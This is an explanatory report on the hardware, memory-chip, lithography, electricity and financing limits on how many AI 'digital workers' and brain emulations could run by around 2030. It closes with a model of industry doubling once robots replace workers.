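Most of the updates in a fixed-step simulation are wasted, because most synapses are silent at any given moment. Event-driven software updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. If neurons fired once a second on average, 10¹⁵ synapses would need 10¹⁵ updates a second instead of 10¹⁸. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the arithmetic by several orders of magnitude, even for their five-compartment model. The reduction is smaller in dense networks that fire often, because tracking the events also takes computation. Detailed neuron models are also hard to run this way, since their voltages change continuously.

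Neuromorphic chips implement artificial neurons and synapses in hardware. Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but about 7,800 would be needed to supply 10¹⁵ synapses. Memory is therefore still the limiting factor, although these machines spend less time and energy moving data than conventional computers do.

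Senk (2026) reviews a contest among neuromorphic computing groups to simulate a standard model of a small piece of cortex. Within a few years, their simulations ran faster than real time and used much less energy.

### Electricity

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so an emulation that fitted on one chip could use as much power as 35 brains. An emulation that needed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take 1,000 chips and up to 700 kilowatts, the power of 35,000 brains. One that needed 10²² FLOP/s would take up to 7 gigawatts, the output of several large nuclear reactors. These figures leave out cooling and assume that the number of chips depends only on arithmetic speed. Holding the 8,000 terabytes of a spiking model in H100 memory would take 100,000 chips, which draw up to 70 megawatts.

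If the processors in the Fudan run, an example of current practice, drew 300 watts each, simulating one second of brain activity used about 500 million joules, compared with the 20 joules a brain uses in that time.

The brain runs on 20 watts, which shows that hardware much more efficient than today's is possible. But nobody knows how much of that efficiency engineers can reproduce in a machine whose contents they can also read out and copy.

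### What researchers have emulated so far

Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal's brain, and the closest attempts involve very small ones. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have had a wiring diagram of them since 1986. Digital versions of the worm can crawl and move towards simulated chemicals, but Schons describes their behaviour as limited and often inaccurate. Philip Shiu and colleagues used a complete wiring diagram of the adult fruit fly's brain to model more than 127,000 neurons, and the model reproduced known circuits for feeding and grooming.

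Mapping of mammal brains is much further behind. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped densely at the level of synapses is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. In a human sample of similar size, researchers had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of about 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. The Fudan model had as many neurons as a human brain, but its builders used an MRI scan of Feng's brain to guide the connections. MRI averages over tens of thousands of neurons, so the model could not reproduce Feng's individual synapses. The model shows that a computer can run a simulation of that size, which is a much weaker result than copying a person.

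*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies a lack of experimental data, more than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. A wiring diagram does not show how each neuron responds to its inputs, and nobody has recorded every neuron of any animal at once. Hanson's procedure also required the rules by which neurons compute, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that even a perfect scan is useless without them.

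### One expensive scan, then cheap copies

Tracing a neuron and its connections costs about $100 in small animals and often $1,000 in rodents. At those prices, mapping one human brain would cost between $8.6 trillion and $86 trillion. The cost has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm, and Schons thinks that automated tracing could bring it to around $1, or about $86 billion for a human brain. Mapping the brain would also produce around a zettabyte (a billion terabytes) of images, at least 300,000 times the memory that the emulation would need while running.

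Making a copy doesn't require repeating any of this. At 100 gigabytes a second, copying 1 to 3 petabytes takes about three to eight hours, and using several connections in parallel would be faster. Emulating a second person would require a new scan, though probably a cheaper one. Schons projects that for mice, the equipment would cost $150 million to $250 million, after which each further brain would cost $30 million to $90 million.

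The cheapest way to enlarge a population of emulations would therefore be to make many copies of a few people. If the first scan cost $100 billion and its owner ran a million copies, the scan would cost $100,000 per copy. If each copy needed thousands of H100s, its chips would cost far more than that.

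## How fast chip production can expand

Neither AI models nor emulations can multiply for long without new chips. The world's capacity to run a fixed AI model has been growing about 3.4-fold a year. That growth relies on a few companies, some of which have already sold everything they can make.

### From wafer to working chip

Companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but do not manufacture them. Most send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company with about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. TSMC prints the circuits onto thin silicon discs called wafers and cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

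A logic die does the arithmetic but needs fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the logic dies and the memory stacks, so TSMC mounts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate).

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. The chip is running in a data centre six weeks to six months after it ships. So even if factories were idle, a sudden rise in orders would take five to ten months to become working hardware.

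Expanding the factories takes longer. The machine figures in the table come from ASML's second-quarter results (2026), and the other output figures come from Epoch AI.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Output | Speed of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | about 65 in 2026 | 30% more planned for 2027 |
| Leading-edge logic wafers | TSMC | 3.2–3.5 million for chips shipped in 2025 | three to four years for a new plant |
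| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion in 2025 | sales value up 94% in 2025 |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | nearly doubled in 2025 |

Packaging has expanded fastest. Monthly capacity grew almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. According to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*, TSMC is aiming for 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Nvidia has secured about half of that year's output. New fabs (chip factories) take the longest to bring online. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

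### Which stage is tightest

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became the main one during 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three memory makers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines to go in them.

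Newer chips also need more memory each. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. Epoch AI found that between early 2024 and late 2025, memory rose from 52% to 63% of what the four big designers spent on chip components.

Leading-edge wafers were easier for AI companies to get than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Phone and computer makers use most of these wafers, and an AI company can outbid a phone maker for them, but AI chips already use nearly all HBM, so there is little to win from other buyers. Wafers are becoming scarce too. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) describes tight supply on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia's newest chips use, and overflow packaging orders going to other firms.

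Memory was probably still the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2026. SK Hynix and Micron have said the memory shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. While it lasts, making more logic wafers adds few AI chips. Designers could put less memory on each chip, but each chip would then run fewer copies on long tasks.

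### Three sources of growth

The amount of new compute each year depends on three things:

*compute produced = leading-edge wafers × share of wafers used for AI × compute per wafer*

Forecasts often use compute per chip instead of compute per wafer, which makes technical progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI lists three standard ways to make a chip more powerful: denser transistors, larger dies, and more dies in one package. Only denser transistors increase the compute from a given area of silicon. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the rated compute of an H100, but it has two large logic dies where the H100 has one, so each die is only about 1.25 times as powerful.

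Future chips will use still more silicon. TSMC plans to increase its largest package from 5.5 times the maximum area of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Nvidia will also reportedly start stacking logic dies vertically in 2028, which saves space in the package but not on the wafer.

According to Epoch AI, the four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion in 2025. Logic dies stayed at 13–14% of that spending, so spending on them rose about 2.4-fold, while newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold. If wafer prices were steady, nearly all of the growth in compute came from using more wafers, and compute per wafer rose about 15%. This is a rough estimate because some of those wafers went into chips that had not yet shipped.

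### How long AI's share can keep rising

The four designers used about 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025. That share can rise quickly, because AI companies only need to outbid other customers, but it can't pass 100%.

Suppose the compute sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, as it has since 2024, and compute per wafer grows 1.3-fold, which is faster than in 2025. If no new fabs open, AI's share of wafers has to grow 2.5 ÷ 1.3 = 1.92-fold a year. It would reach 23% in 2026, 44% in 2027 and 85% in 2028, and run out early in 2029. In general,

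*years left = ln (1 ÷ starting share) ÷ ln (compute growth ÷ (wafer growth × growth in compute per wafer))*

| Yearly growth in wafer supply | Years until AI uses every wafer | Yearly growth in compute sold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 1.3-fold |
| 15% | 4.1 | 1.5-fold |
| 30% | 5.4 | 1.7-fold |

Starting from 24% instead of 12% would make these dates only one to two years earlier. The limit would come sooner than the table shows, because phones, ordinary computers and network equipment also need advanced chips. If AI could take at most 80% of the wafers, growth would slow four to seven months earlier.

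Growth in the total stock of chips would slow more gradually than growth in sales. With no growth in wafer supply, the stock would still grow about 1.8-fold in the first year after AI's share of wafers stopped rising, and 1.6-fold in the second. Its growth would then keep falling towards 1.3-fold a year.

Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to the leading AI companies' share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow little faster than chip production. A forecast that extends one company's recent growth for a decade therefore assumes more compute than the world will have.

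### The world's stock and how long chips last

*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reported that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s and drew over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI later estimated that the equivalent of about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025.

Production in 2026 was larger than that entire stock. Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia had supplied about 65% of the compute sold by the end of 2025. If its share stayed the same, all manufacturers added about 35 million H100 equivalents in 2026, for a total of about 55 million. That is close to the 52 million that Li's growth rate gives, although many of the newest chips will not be running until 2027.

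Retirements have so far barely reduced the total number of chips. Large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years in their accounts, but an owner can keep using a chip for as long as it earns more than it costs to run and its space isn't needed for a better one. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, so owners had little reason to scrap old ones.

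Chips more than five years old make up less than 1% of all chips ever sold if sales grow 2.6-fold a year, but more than a quarter if sales grow 1.3-fold a year. If sales stop growing and chips last five years, the stock levels off at five years' production, with each new chip replacing an old one.

### Export controls and the Horinger site

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips, HBM and lithography machines to China, which limits the output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. They expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips to Nvidia's 5.9 million, and each Huawei chip is much weaker, so its total would equal only 880,000 H100s.

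Memory limits Huawei more than logic wafers do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the advanced capacity of SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. In the report's baseline forecast, Huawei's AI chips needed at most 20,000 of those wafers. But Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

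Shilov (2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so those exports would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's production for the year.

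The controls reduce China's compute much more than the world's. When new rules cut off most Chinese purchases of HBM in December 2024, American designers soon bought nearly all of the supply, so American chips replaced most of the missing Chinese ones. The world still loses the chips that SMIC could have made with enough memory.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the Horinger site's cooling units, and from these worked out how much power its buildings could use. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older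 ones, together equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power.

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies 15 digital workers per H100. At that rate, Horinger could run about 1.2 million digital workers and Colossus 2 about 17 million. The real gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently.

Huawei's Horinger site is growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will have the computing power of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, when its fifth AI building should open. Earlier buildings there took about two years from the start of construction to full operation.

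### Whether lithography caps output before 2030

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that EUV machines will be the final limit on AI chip production in 2028–2030. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks* summarizes his argument. ASML makes about 70 machines a year and might reach 100 by 2030, when about 700 would be in use. Making a gigawatt's worth of AI chips takes 3.5 machines, so 700 machines could supply at most 200 gigawatts. This must be a yearly figure, because each machine prints wafers for many years.

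Two hundred gigawatts a year is about 20 times the power of all the AI chips in the January 2026 estimate, but exponential growth would reach that limit quickly. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, manufacturers would have to add about 1.5 billion H100 equivalents in 2030. To fit within 200 gigawatts, the new chips would need to provide about eight times as much compute per gigawatt as OpenAI's hardware did at the end of 2025. Nvidia advertises a 5.4-fold improvement for its new Rubin chips over the previous generation, so eightfold by 2030 is conceivable. However, the 200-gigawatt limit assumes that every EUV machine in the world is used for AI. If only half of them were, the chips would have to be 16 times as efficient.

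The usual reply is that high prices bring more supply, and ASML's plans already exceed Patel's forecast. Its plan for 2027 implies about 85 machines. In July 2026 it was considering raising output by a further 30% in 2028, to about 110, two years before Patel expected 100. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML was looking for ways to exceed that, because the larger plans still would not meet demand. ASML also sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers, so counting machines understates growth in capacity.

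Increasing machine production would have a limited effect by 2030, because most of the machines in use by then will come from earlier years or existing plans. If ASML reached 110 machines a year in 2028 and stayed there, the total in 2030 would be about 8% above Patel's 700. If its output kept growing 30% a year, the total would be about 24% above 700, enough for roughly 250 gigawatts a year instead of 200. Upgrades and more efficient chips could raise the limit further, but a large increase in the number of machines would mostly help after 2030.

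Chipmakers must also be willing to expand. They have seen several booms end in gluts, and a half-empty fab is very expensive. Elon Musk complained that the rate at which chipmakers are comfortable growing "is much less than we would like", and announced a new chip plant, Terafab. Intel has since joined the project.

ASML does expand supply in response to demand, but slowly. At the peak of the Covid boom, it could meet only about half of its orders, and it announced a large expansion that it could activate when needed. Bits&Chips describes that expansion as only now in full swing. Some customers are already asking to order machines for 2029 and 2030. They would need to start building a new fab by about 2027 to have it ready for a machine that arrives in 2030.

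## Electricity, data centers and the money to build them

A chip can't run copies until its owner has installed it in a building with enough electricity and cooling. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has published the size of its fleet in terms of power. According to Epoch AI, the fleet had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its power tripled each year while its computing capacity quadrupled, because newer chips do more computing per watt. At that rate, a company that wants four times as many copies needs three times as much electricity.

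### How much electricity AI uses

Running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI got this figure by adding up the chips' rated power and multiplying by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. Actual use was lower because not every chip runs at full power.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that annual electricity use by all data centres will roughly double between 2025 and 2030, while use by AI-focused ones triples. By 2030, AI-focused data centres would use about as much as all the others, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. The AI figures in the table follow from these projections. The world totals are also the IEA's, as reported in Down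 To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

| Electricity use | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| AI-focused data centres | about 160 TWh | about 475 TWh |
| The world | 28,200 TWh | 33,600 TWh |
| AI's share of the world total | 0.6% | 1.4% |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, so 475 TWh a year is an average of 54 gigawatts.

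If current trends continue, American AI data centres alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Running constantly at that level, they would use nearly twice as much electricity as the IEA projects for AI data centres worldwide.

The IEA's projection looks too low. If the roughly 35 million H100 equivalents that manufacturers added in 2026 are 40% more efficient than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, they need about 27 gigawatts, which brings the total to 57 gigawatts. Even if data centres draw only two-thirds of that on average, one more year of production at the 2026 level would take them past the IEA's figure for 2030. The comparison is rough, since the IEA may count some AI chips under ordinary data centres. The IEA argues that shortages of equipment and grid connections make faster growth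 before 2030 less likely, but in that case many chips would sit unused until power was available.

The two forecasts lead to very different numbers of copies. AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If AI's electricity use triples in five years, it grows about 25% a year, and compute can grow only about 1.75-fold a year, doubling every 15 months. If power instead doubles every year, as Ostrovsky reports it roughly has, compute can grow 2.8-fold a year, doubling every eight months.

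AI's power use can't keep doubling for long, though. Thirty gigawatts is a little under 1% of the world's average electricity output. If AI's demand doubled every year while the world's supply grew 3.6%, AI would use a tenth of all electricity in 2029 and all of it in 2033. By the previous section's estimates, AI would run out of leading-edge wafers before then. Until the end of the decade, getting enough electricity to particular sites in time is a harder problem than the world's total supply.

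### From empty land to running chips

A developer needs land, permits, builders and either a grid connection or a power plant. Transformers must reduce the voltage of the incoming power before servers can use it. Chips use about 40% of the electricity at an AI data center, and much of the rest goes to cooling and networking. In modern buildings, liquid flowing through metal plates in the server racks carries heat to a water circuit, which releases it outdoors. By 2027 a rack the size of a refrigerator could draw as much power as 65 households, so developers can't simply put the newest chips into halls built for ordinary servers.

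The buildings can go up quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt. Once the roof is finished, fitting out the interior and installing the racks and network typically takes 150 days. Epoch AI uses this figure to estimate opening dates from satellite images. Power equipment can take longer than the building. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the delays for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines on a scale that runs to six years.

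Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, began building a data center in Abilene, Texas, in the second quarter of 2024. In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers, and Abilene became its flagship site. Part of the site was running by September 2025 (Fortune, *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers*, 2025), about 16 months after construction began.

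Filling the site took longer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that 0.6 gigawatts were operating in April 2026. Within a week, Epoch AI lowered the figure to 0.3 gigawatts, a quarter of the planned 1.2. It expected the site to be complete in the third quarter of 2026, more than two years after the start, with the computing power of a million H100s. The completed Abilene site could run about 15 million digital workers, at 15 per H100.

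In neighbouring Shackelford County, the developer Vantage started building a 2-gigawatt Stargate site in the third quarter of 2025. It planned to hand over the first building in late 2026, and Epoch AI projects completion at the end of 2028. Other developers have aimed to build faster. Quartz (2026) reported that the target for Colossus 2 in Tennessee was to reach its first gigawatt within 12 months.

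Chips take five to ten months to go from order to working hardware, so developers usually have to start building a large site before they order most of its chips. If they underestimate demand, faster chip production won't make up for it, because there will be no place to install the extra chips.

### What one digital worker costs to power

OpenAI's fleet used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent at the end of 2025. At 15 digital workers per H100, each worker needs about 73 watts, or 640 kilowatt-hours a year. The average American electricity price is $0.15 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, so each worker's power costs roughly $100 to $130 a year. If OpenAI's published figure leaves out cooling, the cost could be as high as $180 a year. Large industrial customers usually pay less than the average price.

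Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of this, $30 billion is for computing equipment and $14 billion is for everything else, including the building, cooling and land. The table spreads the equipment cost over five years and the rest over fifteen, and leaves out interest and staff.

| One digital worker | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | about $440 |
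| Building, cooling and other site costs | about $70 |
| Electricity | $100–180 |

So electricity is between a sixth and a quarter of the total. The dollar amounts are as uncertain as Epoch AI's count of OpenAI's digital workers. If the count is at the low end of Epoch AI's range, each worker would cost about 18 times as much. Electricity's share would stay the same, because every item in the table rises with the amount of hardware a worker needs. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimates that an hour of expert work takes about half an hour of H100 time, two and a half times as much as Epoch AI's median.

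The same post estimates that there are roughly a billion human knowledge workers. At 73 watts each, a billion digital workers would need 73 gigawatts, or about 2% of the world's electricity. But work that was too hard for GPT-5 may take more tokens. Epoch AI's median implies 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, while *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* suggests watching whether future systems' daily use per worker stays between the low millions and the low tens of millions of tokens. If each worker needed 27 million tokens a day, and each token took as much energy as today, a billion workers would use more than a fifth of the world's electricity.

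Power can be scarce even though it is a small part of the cost, because expensive chips are useless without it. A gigawatt of computing equipment loses about $6 billion in value a year, whether or not it is running, while its electricity costs around $2 billion a year. For an owner who already has the chips, starting a year late would therefore cost about as much as paying double for electricity for three years. This is why developers are willing to build their own power plants when the grid is slow to connect them.

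### Ways around a slow grid

Most of them choose natural gas. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will have their own gas plants, and the Shackelford County site will run entirely on one. Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to open Colossus 1, a 140-megawatt data centre in Memphis, in 122 days. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory diseases, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods.

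Gas is harder to use at a larger scale. A data centre without a grid connection needs spare turbines for breakdowns and sudden changes in demand, so the IEA calculates that it must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. Turbines are also scarce, after orders rose 70% in 2025. The IEA therefore doubts that on-site gas will always be faster than waiting for the grid. It expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States, where about a fifth of the planned projects had begun land clearing or construction.

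Batteries can smooth out the power use of AI servers, which can swing by more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second. The IEA projects that data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. But batteries run down after a few hours, so they can't power a solar site through a long cloudy period, and solar is therefore usually combined with other sources. At the Stargate site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, solar, wind and batteries are supposed to supply 70% of the power, and the site will also have a grid connection.

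Running data centres flexibly could free up much more power. Grids have spare capacity for most of the year because utilities build them for the few hours when demand is highest. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down during those hours, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%. That cut is equivalent to pausing every copy for about 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

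Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, where solar panels can get almost constant sunlight and don't need a grid connection. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 3 square kilometres of solar panels and about 1 square kilometre of radiators at room temperature, since a computer in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 chip in November 2025, and Google announced plans for two prototype satellites by early 2027. The computing power in orbit in late 2026 is negligible compared with the tens of gigawatts on the ground.

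### Local opposition

Communities object to data centres because of their noise, water use, pollution and possible effect on electricity bills. The evidence on bills is mixed. States with many data centres often had smaller price increases than the rest of the country between 2020 and 2025. But in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale electricity prices rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres.

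*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 2026, at least one city or county in most American states had moved to pause data center construction. New York had introduced the first statewide moratorium on new very large data centers, but other states were hesitant to follow. In California, local governments had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans since June, according to LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reported that some governments now act before any developer has proposed a project.

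Voters have been even less friendly to data centres. Of the 47 local ballot measures on them that Americans voted on in 2026 up to 4 November, 46 went in favour of tighter controls (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). A few days later, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium until the end of June 2027.

These votes probably overstate national opposition, because they are mostly held where data centres are already controversial. A local ban also barely changes the total number of copies if the developer builds in the next county. Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centres, but Stargate's site there was the smallest of the seven. Statewide bans would matter more, especially if several large states adopted them. Projects of this size are difficult to move abroad. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating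 capacity and 2.5% of China's, but 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Since large sites take years to build, bans on new projects in 2026 would mostly reduce the number of copies in 2028 and later.

### Paying for it

Five American companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, up to $88 billion. At $44 billion per gigawatt of servers, $828 billion would buy about 19 gigawatts of servers, or up to 27 gigawatts including cooling. That is about what the chips made in 2026 need. The match is partly coincidence, because some of the money goes to other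 things and other companies also build data centres.

Until recently, these companies could pay for their data centres from their profits. In the third quarter of 2026, all of them except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning they invested more than their operations brought in. About a third of the money for AI investment now comes from debt, and lenders have become more cautious. AI companies and their suppliers issued $113 billion of debt in June but only $23 billion in September, according to *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026).

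In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. The Bank also thinks this borrowing may be raising real interest rates worldwide, which would make further data centres more expensive.

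Interest can raise the cost of a copy far more than electricity does. Yields on debt from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose above 15% in October. A company that borrowed the full $44 billion for a gigawatt at that rate would pay $6.6 billion in interest in the first year. The equipment and building lose about $6.9 billion in value each year, so interest would nearly double the capital cost of each copy. Amazon and Microsoft can borrow at much lower rates, so tighter credit would probably shift growth towards the largest companies before it stopped growth.

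Epoch AI is less worried about money, at least in the short run. Its *AI data centers* summarizes a case study of Anthropic, which concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. Anthropic's later results support this. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue grew nearly 50% over the previous quarter and its free cash flow turned positive. But one successful company is weak evidence about the whole industry.

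Longer-term forecasts suggest slower growth. Capital spending by the five largest technology companies was on course to rise about 75% in 2026, and at that rate it would total $17 trillion from 2026 through 2030. Mills reports a projection of only $7 trillion for AI infrastructure through 2030, and the research firm Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion of related revenue in that time. If spending starts at $828 billion in 2026 and totals $7 trillion through 2030, it grows only about 1.26-fold a year. Compute per dollar has recently improved about 1.4-fold a year, judging by the growth in spending and in compute sold. If that continues, the compute sold each year would grow about 1.8-fold, well below the recent 2.5-fold.

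In late 2026, a lack of power or money is delaying particular sites and companies, but the shortage of memory chips still limits the world total more. A lack of money could become the main limit much faster than a lack of power, because lenders can change their minds within months. If they stopped lending, construction of new data centres would stop, but most existing copies would probably keep running, because switching off chips that are already paid for saves little besides the electricity, about $100 to $180 a year per digital worker. If the owner goes bankrupt, a buyer can get the chips cheaply and run just as many copies.

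## How fast industry could grow if machines built the machines

Human workers are still needed to make nearly everything a digital mind runs on, from copper wire to chip plants. Industry can add machines quickly but not workers, and most factories produce nothing without staff. Digital minds could remove that limit if they learned to do all the work, using robots for the physical part. They would run the mines, factories and power plants needed to produce more chips and robots, and the new chips would run more minds.

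### The growth equation

Suppose a dollar's worth of machines and buildings produces *a* dollars of output a year. Their owners reinvest a share *s* of that output in more machines and buildings, while a fraction *d* of the existing ones wears out each year. The total then grows at a yearly rate of

*g = s × a − d*

and doubles every ln 2 ÷ *g* years. If *a* is 0.5, *s* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.1, the growth rate is 0.3 and the doubling time is 2.3 years.

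Economists call this the AK model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* explains that the model assumes output rises in proportion to capital, however much capital there already is. This describes today's economy poorly, because there soon aren't enough people to operate extra machines. Owners therefore have little reason to build many more, and people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. With *s* at 0.2, the example gives zero growth, because all the new machines replace worn-out ones.

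To double every month, industry would have to grow at a continuously compounded rate of 8.3 per year. Even if owners reinvested all output and no machines wore out, each machine would have to produce its own worth about every 44 days. Industry would double in less than 44 days because new machines would immediately help to make more.

### What existing production methods allow

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimated the maximum growth rate in a 2026 series called *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The US government publishes tables of what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Binder combined the 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries, with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. He assumed that robots and computers replace all workers,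 then calculated which mix of industries could reproduce itself fastest.

Each row of the table adds one cost to the rows above it.

| What the estimate includes | Doubling time, factories running day and night with normal stops | Doubling time, factories that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 11 months | 7 months |
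| More expensive minerals and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consuming about half the output | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects a real robot economy to fall between the two columns. Apart from the automation itself, the estimate assumes no new technology.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that machine labour is very cheap, so replacing workers adds little to the doubling time. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour saves its price in wages in six weeks. For mental work, Binder uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, which means one eight-chip server replaces about 130 workers. In the series' own figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computers lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, although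 Binder writes that such an increase would not change growth significantly. The cost of replacing people would matter much more if the workers were detailed brain emulations, which could need thousands of times as much computing as Carlsmith's estimate.

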